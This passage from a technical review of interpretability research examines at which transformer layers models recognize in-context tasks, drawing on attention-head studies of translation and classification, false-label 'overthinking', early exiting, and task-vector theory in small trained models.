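Other studies also find such heads mainly in the middle layers. Sia and colleagues cite work by Bansal and others, who found this for the heads most important to in-context learning in a 66-billion-parameter model. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) reports the same for a model that handles images, on tasks about how objects in a picture relate.

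By contrast, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) selects ten heads in layers 0 to 7 for labeling parts of speech, including three heads in the first layer. Those three are hard to explain as carriers of the task, because a head in the first layer can read only the words themselves, and the comparison prompts contained the same words with the labels shuffled.

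### Aggregation above the middle and the recognition point

In an ordinary run of Gemma-2 2B, some attention heads well above the middle layers still take task information from the examples. This counts against a strict version of the claim that task recognition finishes at mid-depth, in which the model stops using the examples halfway through its layers.

Heads that read the examples in later layers are weaker evidence against the recognition point, since a head may read the examples in layer 20 without adding new information. The pruned circuit doesn't show whether these heads add any, because pruning stopped at a fixed loss of performance and may have left redundant connections.

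If the model gets most of the task information it needs through heads in layers 12 to 17, hiding the examples from layer 12 upward should ruin the answers, while hiding them from about layer 18 upward should have little effect. The recognition point would then lie at a relative depth of about 0.7, deeper than the Llama models' plateaus for translation but shallower than GPT-Neo's. Bakalova and colleagues did not run this test, and the Gemma result comes from one-word tasks.

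### Separate heads for the language and the meaning

For translation, Lasnier and colleagues asked whether the same heads tell the model which language to write and that the answer should mean the same as the source sentence. They ran the model on their corrupted prompts, whose example answers were in assorted languages or had the wrong meaning. They then gave one head at a time its average output from normal prompts and measured

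Δ = log p(correct next token, with the head replaced) − log p(correct next token, without the replacement).

If Δ is large when the languages are mixed, the head carries the target language and is called a language head. If Δ is large when the meanings are wrong, the head carries the requirement to preserve meaning and is called a translation head.

A sentence has many tokens, so the researchers measured Δ at the answer token where the normal and corrupted prompts led to the most different predictions. Measuring at the first answer token instead gave much the same top heads.

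The two groups of heads were mostly separate in Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, across 20 translation directions. In Gemma 3 12B, the top 5% of each group had a Jaccard index (shared heads divided by heads in either group) of 0.13, so about 23% of each group also belonged to the other. The overlap expected by chance is 5%, so the groups are not independent.

Lasnier and colleagues then gave Gemma 3 12B a single sentence between "Q:" and "A:", with no examples or instruction. As the model wrote, they added the average outputs of the top 1% of heads from each group at those heads' own layers. The model translated about as well as with an explicit instruction. Out of English, it averaged 34.9 BLEU, compared with 37.5 for prompts with five examples. (The second figure averages all 20 directions, so the gap is approximate.)

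The model needed both groups of heads to score well. With only the translation heads, it often gave the right meaning but in Chinese or Spanish instead of French. With only the language heads, it answered some sentences with just "Vrai", French for "true". But in three of the five printed examples, the language heads alone led to a complete French translation. A signal to write French may sometimes be enough to make the model translate an English sentence.

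The outputs of the translation heads also transferred between languages. When the researchers combined translation-head outputs from one translation direction with language-head outputs from another, translation quality stayed about the same, except with low-resource languages such as Wolof. Dumas and colleagues likewise found that a model can change the output language while keeping the meaning.

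### Heads that read the name of the language

Lasnier and colleagues measured what each head contributes, but not which tokens it attends to. In *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined attention directly, but only for single words. Their prompts gave an English word in quotation marks, followed by the Chinese name for the Chinese language. In the comparison prompts, "Nothing" replaced the language name. For each head in Llama 2 7B, they replaced its output on the original prompt with its output on the comparison prompt, kept all the other heads fixed, and recorded how much the score of the correct word changed.

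Fewer than 5% of the heads changed the score by more than 1%. These heads were in layers 12 to 20, counting from zero, and in the last two of the 32 layers. Switching them off in order of importance sharply reduced accuracy, while switching off random heads changed it by no more than 2%.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the important heads into three kinds by what they attend to. Source heads attend to the word to be translated, and positional heads attend mainly to neighboring tokens. Indicator heads attend to language names and to punctuation such as the colon, which indicate that a translation should follow and in which language.

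A model could plausibly use indicator heads to recognize translation, but the study's prompts named the language and contained no examples. The study therefore does not show whether the same heads can identify the language from example answers.

Keeping the other heads fixed also favors heads near the top, because it removes any effect that a head has through later heads. A head in the lower half may have most of its effect through those later heads.

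The most important head was in the last layer, but it had almost no effect in the experiment by Lasnier and colleagues, who averaged each head's output over many prompts and so removed anything specific to one sentence. Both results make sense if this head mainly supplies the particular word to write.

### Target-language heads and the masking plateau

If models finish recognizing the target language before the masking plateau, the heads that read it from the examples should lie below that layer. The evidence is thin, because Lasnier and colleagues show most layers only in heat maps. The table gives the heads they name, including the eight in Llama 2 7B that matched earlier studies, with layers counted from one:

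| Model | Heads | Layer, counted from one | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32 layers) | Language | 13, 15, 17, 31 | 0.41, 0.47, 0.53, 0.97 |
| Llama 2 7B (32 layers) | Translation | 10, 13, 13, 16 | 0.31, 0.41, 0.41, 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B (34 layers) | Two strongest language heads | 18, 25 | 0.53, 0.74 |

All the translation heads in the table and three of the four language heads in Llama 2 7B lie below layer 18, where Llama 7B's plateau began for translation into French. The fit is encouraging, but the target languages differ, and the start of the plateau is uncertain by two or three layers.

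The language head in layer 31 is far above the plateau. This is a problem only if the head gets the language from the examples, which it may not. The same head was among the five most important in Zhang and colleagues' word prompts, which had no examples. In a masked run, it could read the language from the final "A:" or from the part of the answer already written. It might still read the examples when they are visible. Replacing the examples' keys and values for this head alone, as Bakalova and colleagues did for whole routes, would show whether it does.

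There is no masking curve for Gemma 3, so the papers do not establish whether the target-language heads as a group lie before the plateau.

The model may also settle different parts of the target language at different layers. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) describes patching experiments on Llama 3 8B, using prompts that named the languages and gave one example. A state from a prompt asking for "red chair" in Dutch, where the adjective comes first, replaced the state in a prompt asking for "green car" in French, where the noun comes first. From layer 14, the model began with the French word for "green", so it had adopted Dutch word order but still used French vocabulary. From layer 17 it wrote the Dutch word for "green", and from layer 19 the Dutch word for "red".

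The researchers traced much of the change in word order to individual heads in layer 14 that had little effect on the choice of language. In sentences with a subject, verb and object, however, word order and language changed at the same layer in this model.

The masking plateau for the closely related Llama 3.1 8B begins at about layer 16 for translation into French, between the layer for word order and the layer for language. If the numbers are comparable, the model can lose access to the examples slightly before the language is settled at the final position. The query tokens could hold the language information in the meantime, but a gap of one or two layers is also within the error of both measurements.

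## Classification: evidence that late layers still read the examples

In text classification, the answer is usually a word that the examples already contain. A prompt might read:

`Review: A dull film. Sentiment: Negative Review: A joy to watch. Sentiment: Positive Review: I laughed throughout. Sentiment:`

In sentiment classification, a model can recognize the task and then rely on its learned associations with the word "Positive", or it can look for examples that resemble the query and copy their label. Copying requires the model to process the query's meaning before it picks a label, so it might still be reading the examples well above the middle layers. Several studies of classification have found signs of this, and in some of them the late reading makes the answers worse.

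### Label words as collecting points

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, proposed that label words such as "Negative" collect information from the examples in shallow layers, and that the final position draws on those words in deep layers. They mainly tested GPT2-XL (48 layers) and repeated some of the tests on GPT-J (28 layers). The prompts had one example per class and came from four datasets, one each for film reviews, question types, news topics and emotions in dialogue.

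They first estimated how much each attention link matters. In each layer, they multiplied the link's weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight:

I(i, j) = | Σ over heads h of a_h(i, j) · ∂Loss/∂a_h(i, j) |.

This measure, called saliency, approximates how much the loss would change if token i could no longer attend to token j. They averaged it separately over the links from earlier text to the label words, the links from the label words to the final position, and all remaining links. In the shallow layers of GPT2-XL, the links into the label words scored high and those from the label words to the final position scored low. In the deep layers, the links from the label words to the final position scored highest. However, these scores are averages per link, and the film-review prompt has only two links from label words to the final position. The hundreds of other links might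 carry more in total, even if each is weak.

Wang and colleagues also define "deep" layers broadly, starting from around the midpoint. In GPT2-XL, for example, they count layers 25 to 48 as deep. A model that read the labels only in layers 25 to 32 would fit their account, and its task recognition point would be at a relative depth of about 0.7, within the range of the masking plateaus for translation and code.

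One experiment tested the account's claim about shallow layers by stopping the label words from attending to any earlier token in five consecutive layers. This often changed the predicted label when done in the first five layers, but made almost no difference in the last five. Isolating randomly chosen other words instead also had little effect. The label words therefore collect useful information in the early layers and no longer need to by the last few. But the final position could still attend to the label words in every layer, so this test doesn't show whether it reads them in late layers.

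The evidence for the late half is a correlation. In each layer, the attention from the final position to each label word was used to predict which label the model would choose. The predictions were scored by AUC, the probability that a chosen label received more attention than a label the model did not choose. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The AUC approached 0.8 in the deep layers of both models.

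This correlation would appear whether the final position reads that label to arrive at "Positive" or the model has already computed that answer and its late heads then attend to the matching word.

A further experiment shows that attention to the labels affects the answer. Wang and colleagues multiplied the attention from the final position to each label word by a trainable factor, separate for each head and layer. Training these factors on four extra examples per class raised GPT2-XL's average accuracy from 51.9% to 68.6%, while adding the same examples to the prompt lowered it to 46.9%. Because they adjusted all layers together, the gain could have come from any depth.

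### Keeping only the label words

If the label words have collected what the model needs, the model should be able to work without the rest of the examples. Wang and colleagues computed the examples' internal states once, kept only those of the label words and the formatting, such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:", and placed them in front of each new query at every layer. They needed the formatting because without it the model tended to answer with common words like "the".

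| What the model keeps | GPT2-XL accuracy (%) | GPT-J accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full examples | 51.9 | 56.8 |
| States of label words and formatting | 45.0 | 55.6 |
| States of formatting and random words, best of 20 sets | 41.7 | 52.3 |
| Text of label words and formatting only | 38.8 | 40.8 |

GPT-J lost about one point and GPT2-XL about seven. Giving the model only the text of the same words worked much worse, so the states hold more information than the words themselves. In GPT-J, though, the best set of random words did almost as well as the label words, so the information is not confined to the labels.

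Inference was 1.8 times as fast on average, ranging from 1.1 times for film reviews in GPT2-XL to 2.9 times for news articles in GPT-J. The speedup was largest where the examples were long. Unlike masking, this method saves computation by dropping tokens, and every layer can still attend to the ones that remain.

### False examples and the critical layer

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models examples with the wrong labels. In their main condition the errors were consistent. For example, every favorable review might be labeled "Negative" and every unfavorable one "Positive". They tested 11 models on 14 classification datasets, with up to 40 examples per prompt. At 40 examples, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower with false labels than with correct ones. On datasets with more than two classes, its errors increasingly followed the false pattern, so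 it was imitating the examples and not just making random errors.

They then used the logit lens to see what the model would have answered if it had stopped at each layer. In the early layers, correct and false examples led to similar accuracy. At a certain depth the two curves separated. Accuracy kept rising with correct examples and fell with false ones, so the model would have done better to stop early. They call this overthinking, and they call the layers where the curves separate critical layers. (These are unrelated to the critical layers in the translation study.)

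The critical layers were nearly the same across datasets. In GPT-J, the curves separated between layers 13 and 14 of 28 on all but two datasets, and in Llama 2 7B between layers 13 and 17 of 32. In classification, false labels therefore start to change the answer decoded with the logit lens at about the depth where Llama models of this size stop needing the examples for translation. The two measurements differ because the logit lens shows when information affects the answer, not when it left the examples. Information from the false labels could have reached the final position some layers earlier in a form the lens does not detect.

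The pattern also depends on the prompt format. In ten of 15 formats for the same film-review dataset, accuracy under false labels rose before it fell. Four formats did not show this, and one worked poorly even with correct labels.

### Removing late attention

To find out which part of the upper layers does the damage, Halawi and colleagues removed either the attention heads or the feed-forward blocks from all layers above a cutoff. The cutoff was layer 16 of 28 in GPT-J, 30 of 48 in GPT2-XL and 32 of 44 in GPT-NeoX. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

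| Model | Labels in the examples | Full model | No late attention | No late feed-forward | No late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | False | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 47.7 |
| GPT-J | Correct | 65.5 | 64.5 | 65.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT2-XL | False | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 44.6 |
| GPT2-XL | Correct | 54.2 | 54.1 | 52.5 | 53.7 |
| GPT-NeoX | False | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 |
| GPT-NeoX | Correct | 61.7 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 62.2 |

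In GPT-J, removing late attention had almost the same benefit as removing the late layers completely, while removing the feed-forward blocks helped very little. The harm from the late layers therefore came mostly from what their attention read. But the benefit was only about 10 of the 28 points lost to false labels, so most of the damage either happened in earlier layers or could no longer be undone in the late ones. Removing late attention did not help GPT-NeoX.

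The rows for correct labels are just as relevant to task recognition. GPT-J lost only one point when the layers above the 16th could not attend to either the examples or the query. This is stricter than hiding only the examples from those layers, and it suggests that ordinary classification does not require reading the examples beyond a relative depth of about 0.57. The model still reads them in later layers, but it hardly benefits from doing so in this setting.

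The accuracy scoring weakens this conclusion somewhat. In a two-class task, an answer counted as right if the correct label was more probable than its own median across the dataset. A model could meet this criterion even if it would have written some other word, so late attention might still be necessary to make the model answer with a label at all.

Halawi and colleagues also looked for individual heads that copy false labels. They scored each head by how much attention it pays to the right kind of label:

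score(h) = attention to labels of examples in the query's class − attention to labels of other examples / (number of labels − 1).

The heads' scores were low in early layers and rose around the critical layers. Removing the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, reduced the accuracy gap between correct and false examples by 38.9% on average and lowered accuracy with correct examples by about one point. These heads were chosen on a toy task of sorting objects into plants, sports and animals, so the same heads seem to copy labels in many tasks. On the toy task, they also raised the false label's score well above the correct label's, which random heads did not do.

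### When every example has the same label

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports a similar reversal in smaller models. Liu gave models eight examples, all labeled "cat", and then described a dog. Six models with up to 8 billion parameters answered correctly at most 12% of the time, compared with 51 to 86% when the labels were balanced. In the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B, the logit lens favored "dog" almost every time at layers 9 to 11 but never at layer 14.

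Liu concludes that the model finds the right answer and then overrides it. The lens result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because all the test items described dogs, so a layer that favored "dog" for every input would also score 100%. Even with balanced labels, the score fell from about 100% in the middle layers to 49% at the end, as one would expect if the middle layers simply favored "dog".

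Patching gives firmer evidence of where the labels take effect. Liu replaced the attention outputs in selected layers with those from a matching prompt that had balanced labels. In the 16-layer Pythia 1B, patching layers 7, 10 and 11 restored 98% of the lost probability for "dog", and patching layer 7 alone restored 48%. In Llama, patching the best five layers (7, 9, 10, 14 and 15) restored 89%. The misleading labels therefore act through middle layers as well as late ones.

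### Stopping the model early

If late layers sometimes make answers worse, a model could stop before it reaches them. Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, turned this idea into a safeguard. At each layer, they compute the probabilities of the possible labels and stop if the highest one reaches a threshold λ. If no layer reaches it, the system ignores the examples and uses the answer the model gives without them. They choose λ on a calibration set with a mixture of correct and false examples, so that the expected value of

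loss = error with examples and early stopping − error without examples

stays below a chosen limit.

Wynn and colleagues' method kept the average loss under the limit on eight classification datasets in versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The guarantee covers the mixture, so the loss on false examples alone can exceed the limit. They report that the method evaluates 53% fewer layers than a more cautious way of choosing λ, so the model does not necessarily skip half its layers. They also had to rule out stopping before layer 16 of 32, because the lower layers often gave wrong answers with high confidence.

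Overthinking appeared on all eight datasets, which extends the evidence to newer models. But stopping early removes the late layers' feed-forward blocks as well as their attention, so the result cannot distinguish late reading of the examples from other late processing. The plots for individual datasets come from a version of Llama 3 8B with extra training to make its intermediate layers more useful, and the pattern may be less clear in other models.

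### "Task recognition" measured at the output

The order that Yang and colleagues found, with heads for "task recognition" deeper than the "task learning" heads that tell labels apart, held in every model they tested, and the gap was large. The table gives the average layer of the top 3% of heads of each kind, with relative depth in brackets:

| Model | Layers | Heads that tell labels apart | "Recognition" heads |
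|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 16.9 (0.53) | 26.2 (0.82) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 14.5 (0.52) | 23.0 (0.82) |
| Qwen2 7B | 28 | 19.1 (0.68) | 24.9 (0.89) |
| Yi 34B | 60 | 36.6 (0.61) | 47.2 (0.79) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 46.3 (0.72) | 56.8 (0.89) |

This seems to put recognition after execution, but the explanation is in how they measure the two. For every word in its vocabulary, a model has an output vector w, and a state makes a word more likely by pointing along that vector. Let a be the output of a head at the final position, and P the projection onto the space spanned by the output vectors of all the labels. The scores are

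recognition(a) = ‖P a‖

learning(a) = average over wrong labels y′ of a · [ w(correct label) − w(y′) ] / ‖P a‖.

A head with a high recognition score writes strongly in the direction of "Positive" and "Negative" as a group, while one with a high learning score raises "Positive" relative to "Negative". "Recognizing" the task here means raising both labels above all other words at the output.

This can easily happen after the model has worked out what the task is. In the film-review prompt, the final position might hold enough information about the task by layer 14 that the model no longer needs the examples, while "Positive" and "Negative" might still rank below "the" until layer 26. The masking test would then place recognition at layer 14 and the output-based test at layer 26, and both would be correct. Yang and colleagues found this kind of delay when they tracked the scores of words through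 the layers. The correct label overtook the incorrect ones after only a few layers, but labels as a group overtook unrelated words much later.

The scores are also biased toward heads near the top of the model, because they exclude any effect a head has through later heads. The recognition score is unsigned, so a head that suppresses the labels can score as high as one that promotes them.

As a group, the heads with high recognition scores do promote the labels. When Yang and colleagues removed them from Llama 3 8B, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the heads that tell labels apart lowered accuracy by about 30 points but reduced the share of valid labels by only about 10 points.

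The recognition heads pay more attention to the labels in the examples than other heads do. Most of these heads are in the top third of the model, which is further evidence that late layers take in information from the examples. It does not prove that late layers have to do so. Removing a head removes everything it writes, including anything it took from the query or the final position. When a prompt had no examples, adding a function vector built from these heads at the middle layer raised accuracy to about the level reached with examples. The upper layers had no examples to read in that test, so one vector was enough to replace the examples.

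### Why arbitrary labels may need a late lookup

In classification with invented labels, the model may read the labels in later layers because the one it needs depends on the query. If "foo" marks favorable reviews and "bar" unfavorable ones, the model has to classify the new review before it can retrieve the matching label. In translation into French, the examples specify the same target language for every query, so the model could read them earlier. This explanation is a hypothesis, because none of these studies compares translation and arbitrary labels in the same model with the same test.

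There is good evidence that late layers still read the examples when the labels are arbitrary. Gao and Gao traced the steps in the 36-layer Qwen3-4B. Heads in layers 10 to 23 write the class of each example into its label token. Two heads in layers 22 and 23 write much of the information about the query's class at the final position. Heads in the upper layers then compare the two and copy the label that matches. To confirm that the upper layers read the labels, Gao and Gao swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt and, in layers 21 to 29 only, moved the resulting values at the label tokens into the original run. This produced 86% of the effect of swapping the labels in the text. The experiment is much stronger evidence of late reading than a correlation with attention, because the lower layers had processed the original labels and so the upper layers must have read the new ones.

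Qwen3-4B also needed several examples, as expected when a model has to learn the labels. It retrieved the right invented label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60 to 80% with two, and 96% with six.

Training produced a circuit in Qwen3-4B that relies on a late lookup, but a transformer could in principle work differently. It could carry both rules to the final position early and choose between them there, after which it would no longer need the examples.

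Meaningful labels should depend less on the lookup, since a model already associates "Positive" with favorable reviews. Halawi and colleagues tested this indirectly by replacing "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". With false examples, the middle layers beat guessing when the labels were real words but not when they were letters. The correct intermediate answers seem to have come from the meaning of the labels, which letters do not supply. (In the study by Wynn and colleagues, middle layers did well even with labels such as "river" and "stone", but there the instruction stated what each label meant.)

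Models can sometimes use word meaning to find the correct label when they can't copy it from the examples. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) reports that accuracy drops sharply when the correct label appears in none of the examples, though usually not to zero. Copying cannot explain the remaining correct answers. Invented labels have no meaning for a model to use. When Liu labeled animal descriptions with assorted nonsense words, models gave 42 to 67% of their probability to those words and less than 0.2% to "dog". A word like "vex" could have become likely only because the model took it from the examples.

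Gao and Gao measured the two influences separately. They gave models the same examples with fitting labels, such as "animal" and "food", and with those labels exchanged. Let R be the part of the preference for the demonstrated label that follows the examples, and P the part that follows the meaning of the words. Then

preference with fitting labels = R + P

preference with exchanged labels = R − P,

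so adding and subtracting the two measurements gives R and P. In three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, R was about 2.7 to 2.9 and P about 2.2 to 2.7, in units of log-probability. With meaningful labels, then, nearly half the preference came from what the words mean, and the rest still followed the examples.

If the lookup is what requires late reading, hiding the examples from layers 21 and up in Qwen3-4B should reduce accuracy to about chance when the labels are "foo" and "bar", but leave many answers correct when they are "animal" and "food". The depth would vary between models. In the 28-layer Llama 3.2 3B, the heads that read invented labels run from layer 14, halfway up, to the last layer.

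## Small trained models and theories of stages

Late reading in classification and early recognition in translation may come from different mechanisms. This is hard to establish in a pretrained model, because nobody knows which tasks its training data contained or how strongly a few examples should favor one task. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small transformer on tasks they design. They can then use Bayes' rule to compute the correct probability of each task after each example, and compare it with the model's internal state.

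### Two dice and five throws

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained one small model on throws of biased dice. Each sequence came from a single die in a fixed set, and the model had to predict the next throw when it could identify the die only from the earlier throws. The die is the task, and the earlier throws serve as demonstrations.

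In an invented version with two dice, die A lands on 6 half the time, die B lands on 1 half the time, and every other outcome has a probability of one tenth. At the start, each die is equally likely to be the one being rolled. Each 6 multiplies the odds on A by five, each 1 divides them by five, and the other numbers leave them unchanged.

| Throw | (start) | 6 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
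| Odds of A against B | 1:1 | 5:1 | 5:1 | 1:1 | 5:1 | 25:1 |
| Probability of A | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Probability that the next throw is a six | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.48 |

The third row is the Bayesian posterior, the correct belief about the task. The last row is the average of the two dice's probabilities of a six, weighted by that belief.

Yan and colleagues propose that the state at position t, in a given layer, is approximately a sum of three parts:

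h(t) ≈ μ(t) + Σ over tasks k of β(k, t) · θ(k) + ν(current token).

Here μ(t) is the average state at that position, and ν encodes the current token. The vector θ(k) is the average state late in sequences from task k, minus the overall average. They call θ(k) a task vector, although they define it by averaging and not by its effect when patched into another prompt. The weights β are nonnegative and sum to one, and the central claim is that they match the posterior.

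With two dice, θ(B) is −θ(A), because both are measured from their common average. The task part of the state is therefore (2β(A) − 1) · θ(A). It is zero at the start, 0.67 · θ(A) after the first six, zero again after the one, and 0.92 · θ(A) after the last six. The 3 changes only the other two parts of the state.

### How well the formula fits

Yan and colleagues tested the formula on dice, linear regression and Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Each test used three tasks at a time. The models had six layers, or 16 for regression. Late in a sequence, the task and the current token together explained more than 91% of the variation in the state at every layer the paper lists. The weights fitted to the states also followed the posterior closely as the sequence grew.

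The formula fits less well near the output. For Markov chains, it explained nearly all the variation in the lower layers, but only 60% and 52% in the last two.

To check that the model uses the weights, they replaced the task part of the state with a random mixture of the task vectors. The output moved toward the prediction that this mixture implies. For dice, the KL divergence between the two fell from 0.11 to 0.03. The later layers therefore take the task from this part of the state.

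The depth at which a state settles seems to depend on how much computation it takes to process the evidence. Identifying a die only requires counting throws, which one attention layer can do. In the dice model, the task and token explained almost all the variation from the first layer onward. When the next symbol depended on the last three symbols instead of one, the layer that tracked the posterior best was one layer deeper.

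A test on a pretrained model also fits this. Yan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct up to 128 first-person statements by one of three personas, such as someone interested in science. At layer 6 of 32, the weight on the right persona rose from 0.33 with no statements to an average of 0.96 with all 128. In a 28-layer Qwen model, the first layer gave the clearest result. But someone interested in science uses scientific words, so averaging the words may be enough to separate the personas, much as a probe can detect French from French words.

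### What the remaining layers have to do

Yan and colleagues prove that if the state at some layer has the form above, with the exact posterior as its weights, then two more transformer blocks and a suitable output step can bring the model's prediction arbitrarily close to the correct Bayesian one. The proof requires that the task vectors and token encodings are linearly independent, that a linear map can remove the position average without disturbing them, and that every possible next token has a nonzero probability. It also leaves out the rescaling step.

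In the dice example, the state after the first six contains the weights 0.83 and 0.17. The first block stores the probabilities for each die and mixes them, which gives a probability of 0.83 × 0.5 + 0.17 × 0.1 = 0.43 for another six. The second block takes logarithms because the output softmax exponentiates its input.

Both blocks have their attention switched off, so they compute only with their feed-forward parts. Hiding every earlier throw from these two blocks would not change the prediction. The theorem therefore gives an exact case in which the natural interpretation of a masking plateau is correct: the task is already in the state, and the remaining layers only apply it.

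It shows that such layers can exist, not that training produces them. The construction is also very large, since the first block needs one hidden unit for every pair of task and token. With 100 tasks and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens that makes ten million units, far more than a layer of any model in the masking experiments. (Yan and colleagues do not claim that this is the smallest possible size.)

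The dice also differ from translation in that the prediction depends on the past only through the task and the current token, so the model has no long query to attend to. A source sentence spans many positions, and a block without attention could not combine information across them. Consistent with this, Sia and colleagues found that translation gets worse when the query is hidden from layers that no longer need the examples.

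### The middle band in 12 pretrained models

Yan and colleagues also looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used 12 word tasks, such as antonyms and English to French, with 20 examples per prompt, and read the state at the separator after the query. At each layer they measured how much of the variation between states lay in the space spanned by the 12 task vectors. In nearly all the models, this share rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle and declined toward the output. The peak was at a relative depth of 0.41 to 0.71. These are six of the models:

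| Model | Layers | Peak layer | Relative depth | Share at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32 | 16 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 18 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 18 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 22 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 20 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the masking plateau for translation into English also begins at layer 13, and the one for translation into French begins about three layers later. The agreement is encouraging, but a peak in this share marks the layer where the task accounts for the largest share of the state, not the layer where the model recognizes the task. The model may have had enough information earlier, or may still be processing the examples.

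On the median task, Llama 3.1 8B got the first token of the answer right only 17% of the time, and the original Llama 3 8B only 8%. Either these models failed at most of the tasks in this format or the scoring missed correct answers, and either way their peaks are harder to interpret. Gemma 3 4B's high peak means less than it seems to, because ordinary prose with no task in it scored 0.38 on the same measure. The other models scored close to zero or below on prose.

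At each model's peak layer, the largest weight identified the correct task out of five at least 97% of the time after four examples, but was about as accurate as guessing after one. This evidence is observational, because Yan and colleagues did not alter the weights in a pretrained model to see whether the answer changed.

They offer a tentative explanation in three stages. The early layers compute general statistics of the context, which are used for both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. By the middle layers, the summary of the context is complete and the state is close to the task vectors. The last layers recode the state to predict the next token, so the task is probably still present but no longer as a separate part. This would be another reason why task vectors fail near the output, besides the small number of layers left to apply them.

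### A state that keeps the whole history

A state can contain a task vector only if the model compresses the context into one. Yan and colleagues built a case where the model does not do this. They took balanced strings of 20 brackets (`(()())` is a balanced string of six) and scattered the brackets among random digits, keeping their order. Each of the 16,796 possible strings serves as a task. The model has to keep track of brackets that may have opened much earlier.

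The six-layer model had stored the complete sequence of brackets so far, rather than just a summary such as the number still open. At a given point in the string, the number of open brackets left 58 to 84% of the variation in the model's state unexplained, depending on the layer, while the complete sequence left only 2 to 4%.

Yan and colleagues conclude that this language has no compact summary. Whether this is true depends on the probability the model assigns to each string. If all 16,796 are equally likely, the number of brackets so far and the number still open are enough to predict the next bracket, because they determine how many ways there are to finish the string. In that case the model stored more than prediction requires. If only some strings occur, the full history helps identify the string.

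The result undermines task vectors more than it undermines the masking plateau. If the current position already contains the complete history, later layers can do without the earlier tokens even though nothing has been summarized. A history of 20 brackets fits into one state, but the definitions of hundreds of invented words probably would not, and the model would have to attend to the prompt again when it needed a particular word.

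### Averaging the context or searching it

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed number of Markov chains with ten symbols. They removed connections one at a time to see which mattered, and found two circuits that treat the context differently.

With few chains, the trained model averages. Its first layer combines each symbol with the one before it and encodes the pair as a vector λ. The attention in the second layer spreads over the whole sequence and takes the mean of these vectors,

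φ = (1/n) · Σ over i of λ(s(i−1), s(i)),

and the last feed-forward block combines φ with the current symbol to predict the next one. The encoding has to be nonlinear, since an average of linear encodings would preserve how often each symbol occurs but lose which symbols follow which. Gibson and colleagues call φ a task vector and this circuit a "task recognition head". When they moved φ from one chain's sequence into another's, the model predicted according to the first chain. A linear decoder could recover the probabilities of the different chains from φ better than it could recover the transition statistics, which agrees with the weights that Yan and colleagues found.

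With many chains, the model instead searches the sequence for what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol. In the sequence A C B A D A, the current symbol is A, and earlier A's were followed by C and D. The first layer gives each position a copy of the symbol before it. The second layer attends to the positions where that copy is an A and averages the symbols there, so the model predicts C or D. This circuit is called an induction head, and researchers had already found it in large language models.

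Above a boundary of about 94 chains, the model first learned to search. With enough further training, it could still switch to averaging, up to an estimated limit of about 7,000 chains.

Gibson and colleagues did not test how either circuit responds to a late cut, and they could not have done so in their two-layer models because both circuits read the context in the last layer. But the equations suggest that the averaging circuit in a deeper model would tolerate a cut at a fairly low layer. The average φ does not depend on the current symbol, so the model could compute it before processing the query. After that it would need only φ and the query, so an experimenter could hide the context from all higher layers.

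A search cannot start until the model has computed what to search for. If that is a single symbol, the search can happen near the bottom of the network, and a cut above it would be harmless here too. If it is the class of a film review, the model first has to process the review, which would explain why Qwen3-4B reads invented labels late. A target language is more like φ and needs no search.

Learning a new task does not always require search, however. An unfamiliar die needs none, because six running counts summarize everything the throws reveal about it. Gibson and colleagues also found that the averaging circuit can handle new chains if φ is large enough and training is diverse enough. Whether a task tolerates a late cut should therefore depend less on whether the model has seen the task before than on whether the needed information can be summarized without the query.

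In models trained on three common tasks and many rare ones, Yan and colleagues found that familiar and new tasks use nearly separate parts of the state. In the middle layers, suppressing the directions of the three task vectors removed at least 84% of the context's contribution on familiar tasks, but at most 13% on new ones. Suppressing another set of directions removed at least 85% on new tasks and at most 4% on familiar ones. The separation disappeared in the last layers, where both kinds of task feed into the same prediction.

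### Reading the context in several rounds

None of this explains why a model would spread task recognition over several layers when one attention layer can average a whole context. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) offers one answer. In their theory, each layer can draw only a few numbers from the examples, and the total over all layers is fixed. If the total is eight, a model can draw all eight numbers in one layer, or draw one in each of eight layers and let each result determine what to measure next.

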